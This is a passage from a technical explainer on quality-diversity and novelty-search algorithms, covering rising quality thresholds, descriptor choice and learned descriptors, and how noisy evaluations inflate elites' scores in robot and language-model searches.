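
mc_g = mc_(g−1) + max(0, (v_g − mc_(g−1)) · S)

Here mc_g is the new threshold and v_g is the quality score at a chosen percentile of the current population. S determines how quickly the threshold follows. In the swarm experiments, v_g was the median and S was 0.25, so the threshold moved a quarter of the way towards the median each time. It never fell. For example:

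| Generation | Median quality | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.0975 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.0975 |

Candidates that fail receive a novelty score of zero, as in minimal-criteria novelty search. Unlike in the original method, they can still enter the archive if they are novel enough. In the third generation, the median has dropped below the threshold, so more than half the population fails.

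The designer no longer has to choose a fixed threshold or find a seed that meets it. But the method needs a quality score that is informative throughout the run, whereas a fixed criterion such as "stay inside the maze" needs only a yes-or-no check.

### What it did for the robot swarm

The charging task was hard for selection by quality alone. The charging station held one robot at a time, and robots used more energy the faster they moved. The quality score depended mainly on how many robots were alive at the end, with a small contribution from their average energy. Standing still saved energy, which raised the score slightly, but a robot that stands still never finds the station. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, selection by quality alone came close to the maximum score in 10 of 30 runs, but in another 10 it never found a swarm in which even one robot consistently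 survived.

Novelty search did well when the descriptor was the number of survivors and their average energy. When the researchers added the robots' speed and their distance from the station, it did much worse. It found many new combinations of speed and distance, but in almost all of them at most one robot survived. The rising threshold largely solved this problem. It produced significantly better swarms than novelty search alone, and it still found the same broad range of behaviours because it only shifted effort towards swarms with more survivors.

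Gomes found that with the longer descriptor, the threshold even increased variety. A swarm can easily die in many new ways, such as at a new speed or in a new place, so novelty search spent most of its time on those. Keeping several robots alive is harder because it requires coordination, and the threshold pushed the search to explore that dimension.

The size of the benefit depends on the experiment. In Gomes's thesis, the best swarms kept four or five robots alive with the rising threshold and only three with novelty search alone. In the later article, where runs lasted 400 generations, novelty search with the shorter descriptor also kept four or five alive, and adding the threshold made little difference. The threshold in the thesis may therefore have mostly sped up the search.

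It is also unclear whether the threshold works better than adding novelty and quality scores. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2014), in *PMCNS*, report that the threshold did better across two swarm tasks. In the thesis, it beat a sum with 75% of the weight on novelty when the descriptor was short, but the two methods did about equally well when the descriptor was long.

*Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* applied a similar test to simulated predators and prey that evolved against each other. It used the current median as the threshold in both populations, without the rule that the threshold can only rise. This was sensible because a predator's score can fall just because the prey have improved, so a threshold that never fell might fail almost the whole population.

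With the threshold at the median, the best prey escaped in 48% of their trials, compared with 37% when both populations were selected for novelty alone and 50% when both were selected for quality alone. Good predators also explored in much more varied ways than they did under selection for quality, so the threshold kept most of the benefit of each method here. Thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles did worse than the median.

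### What a rising threshold throws away

A rising threshold removes stepping stones to better candidates if the rest of the population improves faster. Suppose a maze robot's quality is 1,500 minus its distance from the goal, and 110 of 200 robots have driven into a dead end 50 units from the goal. They each score 1,450, so that is the median. Another robot has started along the real route but is still 200 units from the goal, so it scores 1,300. If the threshold is the median, this robot gets a novelty score of zero, even though it is in a less crowded place than the robots in the dead end.

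In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen tested this kind of threshold in six mazes, with 30 runs in each. It did better than novelty search in two mazes where closeness to the goal was a fairly good guide, but worse in two highly deceptive ones. Overall, its only significant advantage was that more of the candidates it produced could solve the maze. The researchers attribute its poor performance to deception.

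Two other ways of using the same quality score had the highest success rates. One added novelty and quality with equal weight, and the other used Pareto ranking on both. They probably did better because a robot on the real route is marked down for its low quality but still gets credit for novelty, whereas a threshold removes all of that credit.

The charging task was also deceptive, but the rising threshold did no apparent harm there, possibly because a swarm's score improves as soon as a robot finds the station and survives, while a maze robot may have to pass through a long stretch of lower scores before it gets any reward. The smoothing may also have helped, because it gives unusual candidates a few generations to improve before the threshold rises above their scores.

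A threshold based on the median also fails about half the population in every generation once it has caught up with the population's performance, even if every candidate is good enough for the designer's purpose. The test then ranks candidates against each other, which minimal criteria were meant to avoid. Soros and colleagues warn that any rule that lets only a certain percentage of a population reproduce can restrict variety in the same way as an overly strict test.

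CMA-MAE reduces these losses by setting a separate threshold for each cell, so good robots in a dead end don't raise the standard for robots elsewhere on the map. FINS and FI2NS also reduce them, because their second population lets failing candidates have offspring.

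## Can competent solutions still differ only trivially?

Suppose a search evolves programs that sort lists of numbers, and a program may reproduce only if it correctly sorts all thousand test lists. A sorting test can hardly be much stricter. One mutation gives the variables of a correct program longer names, and another adds code that never runs. Both new programs pass because they do exactly what their parent does.

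Whether the search rewards such solutions as new depends on the descriptor. The table shows four correct programs under two descriptors, one based on their text and the other on how they sort a reversed list of eight numbers. Insertion sort takes one number at a time and moves it to its place among those already sorted. Merge sort sorts each half of the list and then combines the halves. The text lengths are made up.

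| Program | Passes | Text: characters, lines | Behaviour: comparisons, extra memory slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | yes | 140, 8 | 28, 1 |
| Insertion sort with longer names | yes | 200, 8 | 28, 1 |
| Insertion sort with dead code | yes | 380, 20 | 28, 1 |
| Merge sort | yes | 390, 21 | 12, 8 |

Under the text descriptor, the three versions of insertion sort are far apart, while merge sort, the only different algorithm, is almost identical to the version with dead code. MAP-Elites might put those two in the same cell and discard one. Under the behaviour descriptor, the three insertion sorts are identical and merge sort differs from them. All four programs get the same test result, so only the descriptor can separate trivial differences from important ones.

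Pugh, Soros and Stanley's *Quality Diversity* (2016) uses the term genetic aliasing for a similar problem, in which different genomes produce similar behaviour. In maze experiments by Gomes and colleagues, greater genetic variety came with less behavioural variety. Higher mutation rates make genomes differ more, but as the rate rose, novelty search spread its robots less evenly over the floor. With NEAT, the correlation between mutation rate and evenness was −0.96.

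Competent solutions can still differ trivially when they are compared by behaviour. A mutated insertion sort could compare the first two numbers another hundred times and ignore the results. It would then make 128 comparisons instead of 28 and count as new. A quality score that rewards speed might not remove it from a MAP-Elites map, because the padded program could be the only one in its cell.

### Aligned and unaligned descriptors

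The descriptor also affects whether a search finds competent candidates. Pugh, Soros and Stanley call a descriptor aligned with quality if finding new behaviours tends to lead to better ones. A robot's end point in an enclosed maze is highly aligned, because a search that keeps finding new end points eventually finds the goal. The number of legs on a virtual creature is unaligned, because a search can try every number without finding a good walker. A descriptor is likely to be aligned if candidates with the same descriptor value have nearly the same quality and the best quality changes little between neighbouring values.

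A descriptor's alignment with quality is different from its relevance to the designer. A designer may want creatures with different numbers of legs but not care about the difference between two end points a centimetre apart. Most quality-diversity applications up to 2016 used unaligned descriptors because those captured the variety people wanted.

The amount of irrelevant variety under an aligned descriptor also depends on the task. Gomes and colleagues used end points as the descriptor in all six of their mazes, but the share of the space that a robot does not need to cross to reach the goal ranged from about 30% in one maze to 99.5% in another, which had no outer boundary.

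Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) showed in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* that alignment affects how well these algorithms perform. In their fairly simple maze, unaligned descriptors often delayed the first passable solutions. The 2016 study tested whether the algorithms would fail completely in harder mazes.

It used three mazes, each with several routes to the goal. The small maze had one trap, around the start, and a generous time limit. The other two, called gauntlets, each had four routes made of chains of smaller mazes, with more traps and strict time limits. Some routes were easier than others in the asymmetric gauntlet, while all four were about equally difficult in the symmetric one, which was the hardest of the three mazes.

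The researchers compared 15 set-ups, running each 20 times in every maze, for a total of 900 runs. Each run lasted 250,000 evaluations in the small maze and a million in the gauntlets. The set-ups used end points, headings or both as the descriptor. The heading descriptor divided a trial into five equal periods and recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

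The researchers used headings to represent the variety they wanted, so they calculated every run's QD-score over those 1,024 cells, whichever descriptor the search had used. During the search, they measured quality by straight-line distance to the goal, which is deceptive. For the final scores, they used the length of the shortest drivable route instead, so a robot behind a wall got no credit for being close to the goal.

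| Maze | Headings or end points? | Set-ups with the highest QD-scores |
|---|---|---|
| Small | headings better | both descriptors, or local competition with headings |
| Asymmetric gauntlet | about equal | local competition with both descriptors |
| Symmetric gauntlet | end points better | local competition with both descriptors, or with end points alone |

In the hardest maze, then, searching for new headings was a worse way to collect varied headings than searching for new end points.

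Even in the small maze, MAP-Elites sometimes failed when it used headings. A perfect score was 1,024,000, or 1,000 for each cell. Most of its runs scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but three scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. All three filled every cell, but many cells held poor robots, most of which never left the trap around the start.

In both gauntlets, every set-up that used only headings made significantly less progress through the maze than selection for quality alone. In the symmetric gauntlet, only one of them found any solutions, and it found two in 20 runs. Every set-up that included end points did significantly better than selection for quality alone. The difference makes sense because a robot can turn to new headings without leaving a dead end, so rewarding new headings gives the search no way out. *An Extended Study Of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2016) also reports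 that searches with an unaligned descriptor miss the best solutions when a problem is deceptive enough.

### Using two descriptors at once

The most consistent method was a version of novelty search with local competition that used both descriptors. It scored each robot on the novelty of its end point, the novelty of its headings, and the share of robots with similar headings that it beat, then combined the three scores by Pareto ranking. Rewarding novel end points got the search out of traps, and using headings preserved the variety the researchers wanted. In the symmetric gauntlet, local competition with end points alone reached a similar QD-score, but more slowly.

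A second descriptor hinders search if the only aim is to reach the goal. In the symmetric gauntlet, novelty search and local competition using end points alone made significantly more progress than the set-ups that used both descriptors.

MAP-Elites can use two descriptors by keeping a separate map for each and offering each new candidate to both. A single map combining the descriptors would need far too many cells. If the end points also had 1,024 cells, the combined map would have more than a million.

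Pugh, Soros and Stanley suggest a way to check whether a second descriptor is necessary. The designer first searches for quality alone. If that regularly solves the task, one descriptor may be enough. Otherwise, the designer runs novelty search with the descriptor that is supposed to be aligned. Novelty search should at least do better than the search for quality.

None of this shows that 1,024 kinds of heading are worth having. In the small maze, robots have time to wander, so one may loop west before going to the goal while another loops east. Both solve the maze and fill separate cells, but most people would see them as the same solution with a different detour. A set of solutions with a perfect QD-score can therefore still include plenty of irrelevant variety.

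### Learning a descriptor from data

A hand-made descriptor limits the search to differences the designer thought of. AURORA, an algorithm from Antoine Cully's group at Imperial College London, learns a descriptor instead. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) describes how it works.

AURORA starts with raw data from each candidate's trial, such as an overhead picture of where the robot ended up. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. An autoencoder, which is a type of neural network, compresses them to a few numbers, ten by default, and then tries to rebuild the picture from those. Training makes the rebuilt picture more like the original. The ten numbers serve as the descriptor, and the program repeats three steps:

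1. It runs an ordinary quality-diversity search with the current descriptor.
2. It trains the autoencoder further on the data from every candidate in the collection.
3. It recalculates all the descriptors.

In the experiments, training took place after 10, 30, 60 and 100 iterations of the search, and then at ever longer intervals.

Nobody can predict the scale of the learned numbers, so the designer can't decide in advance how far apart two candidates must be. AURORA instead adjusts the minimum distance d to keep the collection near a target size N:

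d ← d · [1 + K(C − N)]

C is the current number of candidates and K is a small positive constant. When the collection is too large, d rises and fewer candidates qualify, and d falls when the collection is too small. The drawback for our question is that the rule lets in smaller and smaller differences, whether or not they matter, until the collection reaches its target size.

Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA in simulation on a wheeled robot in a maze, a six-legged robot, and an arm that pushed an air-hockey puck. They ran each version 20 times. AURORA's collections covered the possible final positions almost as well as those from a version that used those positions as its descriptor.

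It also found variety that this descriptor ignored. The six-legged robot finished in a wider range of body orientations, as long as the learned descriptor had more than two numbers. In some runs, the robot learned to roll onto its back. The puck took more varied paths to the same places, but the average quality across its final positions was lower than with the hand-made descriptor.

### When a learned descriptor records the wrong things

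An autoencoder learns whatever helps it rebuild its data. If a lamp flickered in the corner of the picture, some of the ten numbers might encode the flicker. An autoencoder trained on the text of sorting programs would have to use some of its numbers to encode variable names. In either case, the candidates could pass any quality test and still differ only trivially.

The way a learned descriptor is trained can also distort it. In the maze task, the picture contained essentially the same information as the robot's final position. Yet when AURORA used only two learned numbers, some robots that finished very close together had very different descriptors. Grillotti and Cully trained a new autoencoder from scratch on the same robots, and its descriptors matched their final positions better. This suggests that the distortion came from training the original autoencoder in stages while the search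 explored the maze unevenly.

The choice of parents can make a descriptor worse. One version of AURORA favoured parents that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, on the theory that they were surprising. With the six-legged robot, this version's coverage fell after 5,000 iterations. Grillotti and Cully suspect that it collected too many outliers, which interfered with the autoencoder's training.

Their later algorithm, RUDA, tries to steer a learned descriptor towards relevant differences. Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, note that a repertoire has limited room, and AURORA may fill it with behaviours that are useless for the task. RUDA regularly tries to solve the task with its current collection and records which candidates it used. It then gives each new candidate x a relevance score r(x), which is 1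 divided by its mean distance to the 15 nearest useful candidates, and stretches its distance from any other candidate y:

distance(x, y) = r(x) · ‖b(x) − b(y)‖

Here b is the learned descriptor. Suppose two new candidates are both 0.1 from their nearest neighbour, and the minimum distance for admission is 0.15. The first is on average 0.5 from the useful candidates, so its relevance is 2. This multiplies its distance to 0.2, and the program admits it. The second is on average 2 from the useful candidates, so its relevance is 0.5. Its distance becomes 0.05, and the program rejects it as too similar.

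Grillotti and Cully compared RUDA with AURORA on three tasks for a simulated six-legged robot, with ten runs each. When the task was to reach random targets, RUDA needed fewer actions than AURORA, though a hand-made descriptor did best. When the task was to move forward fast, RUDA's collection had fewer kinds of gait than AURORA's overall, but more kinds that covered at least 1.4 metres in three seconds. Much of the variety RUDA lost was therefore among slow gaits.

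In that task, the "useful" candidates were the ten that travelled farthest, so relevance worked much like a quality score. The method can't help a designer who wants interesting variety but has no task to show which candidates are useful.

Recent papers still disagree about how to obtain a descriptor. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) proposes another learned descriptor because AURORA needs many heuristics and extensive fine-tuning, while *AutoQD* (2025) still compares its own method with AURORA. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) uses learned features on physical robots. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which studies generated sounds, warns that hand-made descriptors can miss important relationships and that trained classifiers can inherit biases from their data. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven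 Quality-Diversity*, a language model writes the descriptor, choosing moments to compare, such as when the gripper first touches an object.

### Learning from human judgements

Another option is to ask people which candidates look alike. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, show a judge three candidates and ask which of the last two is more like the first. If the judge picks the second, training changes the descriptor to reduce this loss:

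L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the candidates' descriptors, D is the distance between them, and m is a margin. Suppose m is 1, the second candidate is 2 away from the first, and the third is 2.5 away. The loss is then 0.5, and it reaches zero once the third is at least 1 farther from the first than the second is.

The first judgements concern random candidates, which are mostly poor, so they may reveal little about how good candidates differ. The program therefore keeps collecting judgements on candidates from its current archive and updates the descriptor. With a simulated robot arm, the final archive's QD-score was 56.4 with these updates, compared with 31.8 when the descriptor was learned only once at the start.

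Ding and colleagues used MAP-Elites to compare descriptors on the arm and a maze. In both tasks, they wanted variety in final position, so they calculated the QD-scores over positions.

| Descriptor | Arm: everything found | Arm: final archive | Maze: everything found | Maze: final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA (best of four versions) | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| Human feedback, with updates | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
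| Final position | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

The human-feedback method found almost as good a range of candidates as the search that used positions directly. But in the maze, its final archive scored little more than half as high as the candidates it had found, and no better than AURORA's archive. Its descriptor probably put robots with different end points in the same cell, so one replaced another. A learned descriptor can therefore discard relevant variety as well as keep irrelevant variety.

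In these two tests, a program, not people, answered the questions using the true positions. The results therefore show that the method can approximately recover a known descriptor from perfectly consistent answers. People are less consistent, and may disagree about which differences matter.

Ding and colleagues also used the method to generate pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image-generation model. They took the similarity judgements from a model trained on human ones. Measured with that model, the mean distance between pictures rose from 0.405 with ordinary sampling to 0.517. This is weak evidence by itself, because the search's descriptor was trained on the same model's judgements. A small blind user study is more convincing. Users found the new method's pictures more diverse in 66.7% of cases and the ordinary ones more diverse in 24.8%, and they preferred the new method's pictures by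 58.4% to 31.9%.

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also learns a descriptor from people's answers, and reports that this descriptor matches their requirements much better than one learned from data alone. But people can judge how similar solutions are without considering whether the differences matter. If judges see only the text of the four sorting programs, they may well decide that the two long ones are most alike.

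### Can a trivial difference be a stepping stone?

Some differences that seem trivial may be worth keeping because later mutations could build on them. Suppose the dead code in the insertion sort contains instructions for using a second list, which merge sort needs. A later mutation might activate those instructions. If the search had discarded the program as a duplicate, it would have had to find them again.

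Pugh, Soros and Stanley's experiments provide some evidence for this. In one set-up, MAP-Elites kept two robots in each cell. The first was the best found so far, as usual. A new robot that was worse than the first had a 30% chance of taking the second slot, however bad it was. The second robot added no variety that the descriptor measured. Yet with end points as the descriptor, this version made significantly more progress than ordinary MAP-Elites in both gauntlets. It was also the only method that found any solutions in the symmetric gauntlet using headings alone.

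The result doesn't prove that the second robots helped because they were genetically different. They also let the search store up to twice as many candidates and use lower-quality parents, and either change could explain some of the benefit. The ancestries that Mouret and Clune traced through their map don't settle the question, because those ancestors were in different cells and so didn't look like duplicates.

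There is also evidence that more differences do not necessarily help. Searches that collected new headings made less progress in the gauntlets than a search that ignored variety of behaviour. Gomes and colleagues found that novelty search worked best at fairly low mutation rates, although higher rates produce more genetic differences. A designer who wants to keep every duplicate as a potential ancestor therefore needs some reason to expect useful descendants from them.

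A search can also keep solutions as potential parents without counting them as variety. In the version with two robots per cell, both could become parents, but the QD-score counted only the best robot found for each combination of headings.

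## What happens when the measurements are noisy?

Most of the methods described so far keep or discard a candidate after measuring it once. If the same robot can travel four metres in one trial and six in the next, some candidates are kept because they had a good trial. Always choosing the highest scores makes this worse, because it favours candidates with lucky trials over those with unlucky ones.

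### One lucky trial among many

Suppose the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and a candidate's true quality is two standard deviations below the threshold of a minimal criterion. The candidate passes a single trial only 2.3% of the time. But if the search produces 100 such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

The designer could require two independent passes. Each bad candidate then gets through about 0.05% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 100 gets through drops to about 5%. This adds few trials, because only candidates that pass the first need a second, but it also rejects more good candidates. The table compares this rule with averaging, using a good candidate whose true quality is one standard deviation above the threshold.

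| Test | At least one of 100 bad candidates passes | A given good candidate passes | Trials needed for the 100 bad candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | 90% | 84% | 100 |
| Two trials, both passed | 5% | 71% | about 102 |
| Average of two trials | 21% | 92% | 200 |
| Average of four trials | 0.3% | 98% | 400 |

A longer search makes any of these tests more likely to let a bad candidate through. With 1,000 bad candidates, the chance that at least one passes twice is about 40%, and with 10,000 it is over 99%.

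A false pass does more harm in some algorithms than in others. In minimal-criteria novelty search, the children of a candidate that passed by luck have to pass trials of their own, and nearly all of them fail if they are as bad as their parent. In MAP-Elites, a lucky candidate keeps its recorded score and can continue to produce children for the rest of the run.

### Lucky elites

Suppose 100 candidates of equal quality arrive in the same cell, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 above their true quality on average. If a candidate that is truly better by 1 then arrives, it must score at least 1.5 above its own average to replace the elite, which happens about 7% of the time. When a luckier candidate gets in, the recorded score rises and the cell becomes even harder to enter.

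If the candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analyse language-model systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a change if it scores better. If true quality and noise are both normal and the errors are independent, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

real share = s² / (s² + e²)

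Here s is the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates, and e is the standard deviation of the noise. If both are 1, the best of 100 candidates appears to lead the average by about 3.5, but only half of that lead is real. If e is twice s, only a fifth of the lead is real.

In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the best simulated hopping robot that MAP-Elites found had a recorded score of 2,648.31, but when the researchers watched it, it hopped forward a few steps and fell down. On this task, MAP-Elites had a significantly higher QD-score than one of the paper's two new algorithms. Yet on every task, the recorded scores of both new algorithms' elites held up significantly better in fresh trials than those of MAP-Elites' elites. A comparison of recorded QD-scores can therefore favour the algorithm whose elites had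 the luckiest evaluations.

### Noise that looks like coverage

An error in measuring a candidate's descriptor can put it in a cell where it does not belong. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that walks on four legs but appears to use three because of a faulty sensor reading. It is faster than any real three-legged walker, so it takes their cell and keeps them out. The map then appears to contain a three-legged gait but has lost the real ones.

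Noise can also fill cells that would otherwise be empty. Suppose a search makes 100 copies of a robot whose true descriptor lies at the centre of a cell, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of one cell width. On a one-dimensional map, the copies fill about six cells on average. With the same noise in each of two dimensions, they fill about 22. Coverage rises as if the search had found about 22 kinds of behaviour, although it has found only one.

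*Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) lists noisy environments as a limitation of novelty search and of quality-diversity algorithms in general, and suggests selecting for robustness to noise as well as for novelty.

### Running each candidate more than once

The simplest remedy is to run every candidate N times and use the average. This divides the standard deviation of the error by √N, so halving it takes four times as many trials. A program limited to 1,024 trials per generation can test 1,024 new candidates once each or 32 candidates 32 times each. Repeated testing can also hinder exploration by removing fragile candidates that might have had better descendants.

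Averaging many trials may still put a candidate in the wrong cell of the map. Flageat, Grillotti and Cully (2023), in *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains*, tested a simulated arm on a map of 100 by 100 cells. They found that when the descriptor noise has a standard deviation above 0.1, most averages of fewer than 100 trials land in the wrong cell. If the map is one unit wide, each cell is 0.01 wide, which equals the standard error of a 100-trial average when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

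In another of their tasks, the noise occasionally reduced quality by a large amount, and plain MAP-Elites did better than a version that averaged 30 trials. If such a drop happens in 1% of trials, it affects 1% of single-trial scores but 26% of 30-trial averages. It would almost never affect the median. *When resampling to cope with noise use median not mean* (2019) proves that in some settings averaging cannot solve a problem efficiently even with more trials, while taking the median adds only a logarithmic factor to the running time. But the median can hide real failures. A robot that falls in 40% of its trials has a median score like that of a robot that never falls.

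*MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling* (Justesen, Risi and Mouret, 2019) describes a method meant to run trials only where they matter. A new candidate can replace an elite only if it is still better after the same number of trials, and each time a candidate loses, the program runs the elite again. Extra trials may show that an elite belongs in a different cell, so the method also lets elites "drift" to new cells and keeps runners-up to fill the cells they leave.

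Drifting was essential when descriptors were noisy. In a later comparison by Flageat and Cully, adaptive sampling without it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. Repeated trials had confirmed that some misfiled elites were very good, which made them almost impossible to remove from cells where they did not belong. With drifting, the method did about as well as giving every candidate 50 trials, with fewer evaluations. Its main drawback is that it is slow, because the choice of the next trial often depends on the result of the last one. In the Extract-QD experiments, it took orders of magnitude longer than methods that ran their trials in parallel.

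### Several occupants per cell

In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) proposed a way to limit the effect of lucky scores without running any candidate twice. Each cell in their Deep Grid holds up to 50 candidates. A new candidate always enters its cell, replacing a random occupant if the cell is full. To choose a parent, the program picks a cell at random and then picks one of its occupants, with higher-scoring occupants more likely to be chosen.

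A lucky score therefore cannot protect a candidate from replacement. In a full cell with 50 places, each occupant has only a 13% chance of surviving the next 100 arrivals. A candidate has a lasting influence only if its children tend to land in the same cell and score well enough to become parents. The children of a misfiled candidate mostly land elsewhere, so the cell gradually fills with candidates that belong there.

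Flageat and Cully added normal noise to quality and descriptors in three tasks: a mathematical function, a simulated arm with eight joints and a simulated six-legged robot. The maps had about 10,000 cells. They ran each method 50 times with 20 million evaluations per run, except on the six-legged robot, where they ran each method ten times with 5 million. They then checked each cell with 50 new evaluations. Less than 20% of plain MAP-Elites' elites were in the right cell, compared with about 80% for Deep Grid.

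This comparison may make Deep Grid look better than it is. The researchers averaged over several occupants of each of its cells, and that average can fall inside the cell even if some occupants really belong in the cells on either side. However, the averaging also lowered Deep Grid's measured quality, and Deep Grid still had the highest total quality of the noisy methods.

Deep Grid relies on candidates in a cell being similar enough to stand in for each other. If the noise is large compared with the size of the cells, unrelated candidates end up in the same cell, and one candidate's score is little help in estimating another's.

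### Measuring what is really on the map

In 2023 Flageat and Cully set out a general framework for these problems, called uncertain quality-diversity. It treats a candidate's quality f and descriptor d as distributions instead of fixed numbers. The aim is to find a set of candidates that maximises

E[f₁] + E[f₂] + … + E[fₙ], with each E[dᵢ] inside candidate i's cell

where E means the average over all possible trials. The map the program reports is called the illusory archive. To get the corrected archive, researchers run every elite many more times, move each to the cell where it belongs, and keep the best if several belong in the same one. For example:

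| Elite | Recorded cell and quality | Cell and quality after many trials | Corrected archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cell 1, quality 9 | cell 1, quality 6 | kept |
| B | cell 2, quality 8 | cell 1, quality 5 | loses to A |
| C | cell 3, quality 7 | cell 3, quality 6 | kept |
| D | cell 4, quality 6 | cell 3, quality 4 | loses to C |

If the map has four cells, its recorded coverage is 100% and its QD-score is 30. The corrected figures are 50% and 12.

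At 512 extra trials per elite, the number used in the Extract-QD study, correcting a full map of 1,024 cells takes more than half a million extra trials. The correction also comes too late to recover good candidates that the search discarded in favour of ones that scored well by chance.

The framework compares methods by giving each the same number of trials per generation, so a method that repeats trials has to test fewer new candidates. Flageat and Cully's comparison again showed that MAP-Elites performs poorly under noise. One of their new methods, archive-sampling, retests every candidate on the map each generation, and it significantly outperformed methods that give each candidate a fixed number of trials. But if the map has 1,024 cells with two candidates in each, archive-sampling needs 2,048 trials per generation before it tests anything new.

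### Spending a quarter of the trials on checks

Extract-QD avoids this problem by re-running only some elites at a time. Its main algorithm, Extract-MAP-Elites, uses 25% of each generation's trials for this, so with 128 trials it can test 96 new candidates and re-run 32 old ones. Each cell holds up to eight candidates, and those ranked higher are more likely to be re-run. The program removes a chosen candidate from the map, adds the new result to the candidate's record and makes it compete for a place again. An elite that scored well by luck can then lose its place, and one filed in the wrong cell can move to another.

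Flageat and colleagues tested it on a simulated eight-jointed arm, six-legged robot, two-legged walker and four-legged robot called Ant. The arm had noise in either its quality score or its descriptor, and the six-legged robot had noise in both. The walker and Ant started each trial with slightly different joint positions and speeds. The maps had 256 or 1,024 cells. Each method had 1,024 trials per generation and ten runs per task, and the researchers compared the QD-scores of the corrected archives.

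| Method | Use of trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | one per new candidate | among the worst on every task |
| Fixed sampling | 32 per new candidate | good with descriptor noise, but explored poorly on harder tasks such as Ant |
| Adaptive sampling | more for elites that face challengers | good on the arm, poor on tasks with more parameters |
| Archive-sampling | whole map again each generation | among the best, but unaffordable on the six-legged robot and Ant |
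| Deep Grid | one per new candidate, many candidates per cell | strong unless descriptor noise was large compared with the cells |
| Extract-MAP-Elites | a quarter for checking elites | matched the best method on every task and beat all others on Ant |

The lead on Ant was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The researchers also added the same checks to PGA-MAP-Elites, an algorithm that uses reinforcement learning to improve its candidates. With 128 trials per generation, the version with checks did significantly better on all three walking and running tasks they tried (p < 0.005), even though it tested a quarter fewer new candidates. So, at least on these simulated robots, checking old elites helped more than testing additional new candidates.

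### An accurate average can hide an unreliable elite

Suppose a robot finishes a metre to the left of a target in half its trials and a metre to the right in the other half. Its average position is exactly on the target, so a perfectly corrected map puts the robot in a cell it never reaches, and someone who chose it to reach the target would see it miss every time.

An elite is reproducible if it behaves much the same from one trial to the next. In one benchmark task, Flageat and colleagues gave every arm position the same quality but made the descriptors of some positions much noisier than those of others. Neither MAP-Elites nor the version that averaged 30 trials favoured the steadier positions, because neither rewarded reproducibility.

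Selecting only for reproducibility would reward doing nothing, because a robot that stands still is more reproducible than any robot that moves. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) describes a more realistic choice between a robot that reliably walks at 90% of the maximum speed and a faster one that is more likely to fall. Neither is better for every purpose, so the designer has to decide how much speed to give up for a lower risk of falling.

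One of its methods lets the designer set two tolerances. A new candidate can replace an elite if it improves quality without losing more than a set amount of reproducibility, or improves reproducibility without losing more than a set amount of quality. A large enough gain in either is also enough. Another method keeps several candidates in each cell, from the fastest to the steadiest, so that the designer can choose after the search. The paper reports that its methods outperformed earlier ones, and suggests that they kept useful stepping stones that a search for performance alone would have missed.

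ARIA, a method for making an existing archive more reproducible, uses 1,024 to 2,048 trials per candidate. That is feasible in a fast simulator but hardly on a physical robot.

### Noise in searches that use language models

Language models often answer the same question differently, and researchers usually score them on a small set of questions, so lucky scores are common too. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for ways to combine small language models that write code. When the researchers averaged five runs instead of relying on one, scores dropped by 5–7%. Each generation used only 25 problems, so one lucky answer raised a score by four percentage points. The candidate that did best on re-testing did not come from the run with the highest score during the search.

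*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared random search with CMA-ES, an optimiser that moves its sampling towards high scorers, as ways of finding reward functions. The best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 during the search, but the winning CMA-ES finalist scored 0.596 when re-tested with fresh random seeds. The winning random-search finalist rose from 0.610 to 0.632. Choosing candidates by their scores favours lucky ones, which can explain why all the CMA-ES finalists fell, but not why all the random-search finalists rose. The paper notes that the new seeds may have differed in difficulty.

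Hu and Tang measured the effect more directly by testing each final instruction on 600 questions that the search had not used. When the search reused the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high. Using more questions produced larger real gains on a question-classification task but not on school maths problems, and none of the stricter acceptance rules they tested beat keeping whichever instruction scored higher. Their searches kept only one instruction at a time, so a search that keeps many candidates might respond differently.

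A fair comparison also requires candidates to face the same questions, or scores adjusted for question difficulty. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) found that a method can rank candidates accurately overall and still make poor decisions about which to keep in the top ten. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) adopts remedies from robotics, Extract-QD's stored results and periodic checks of elites, to handle random variation in a language model's answers.

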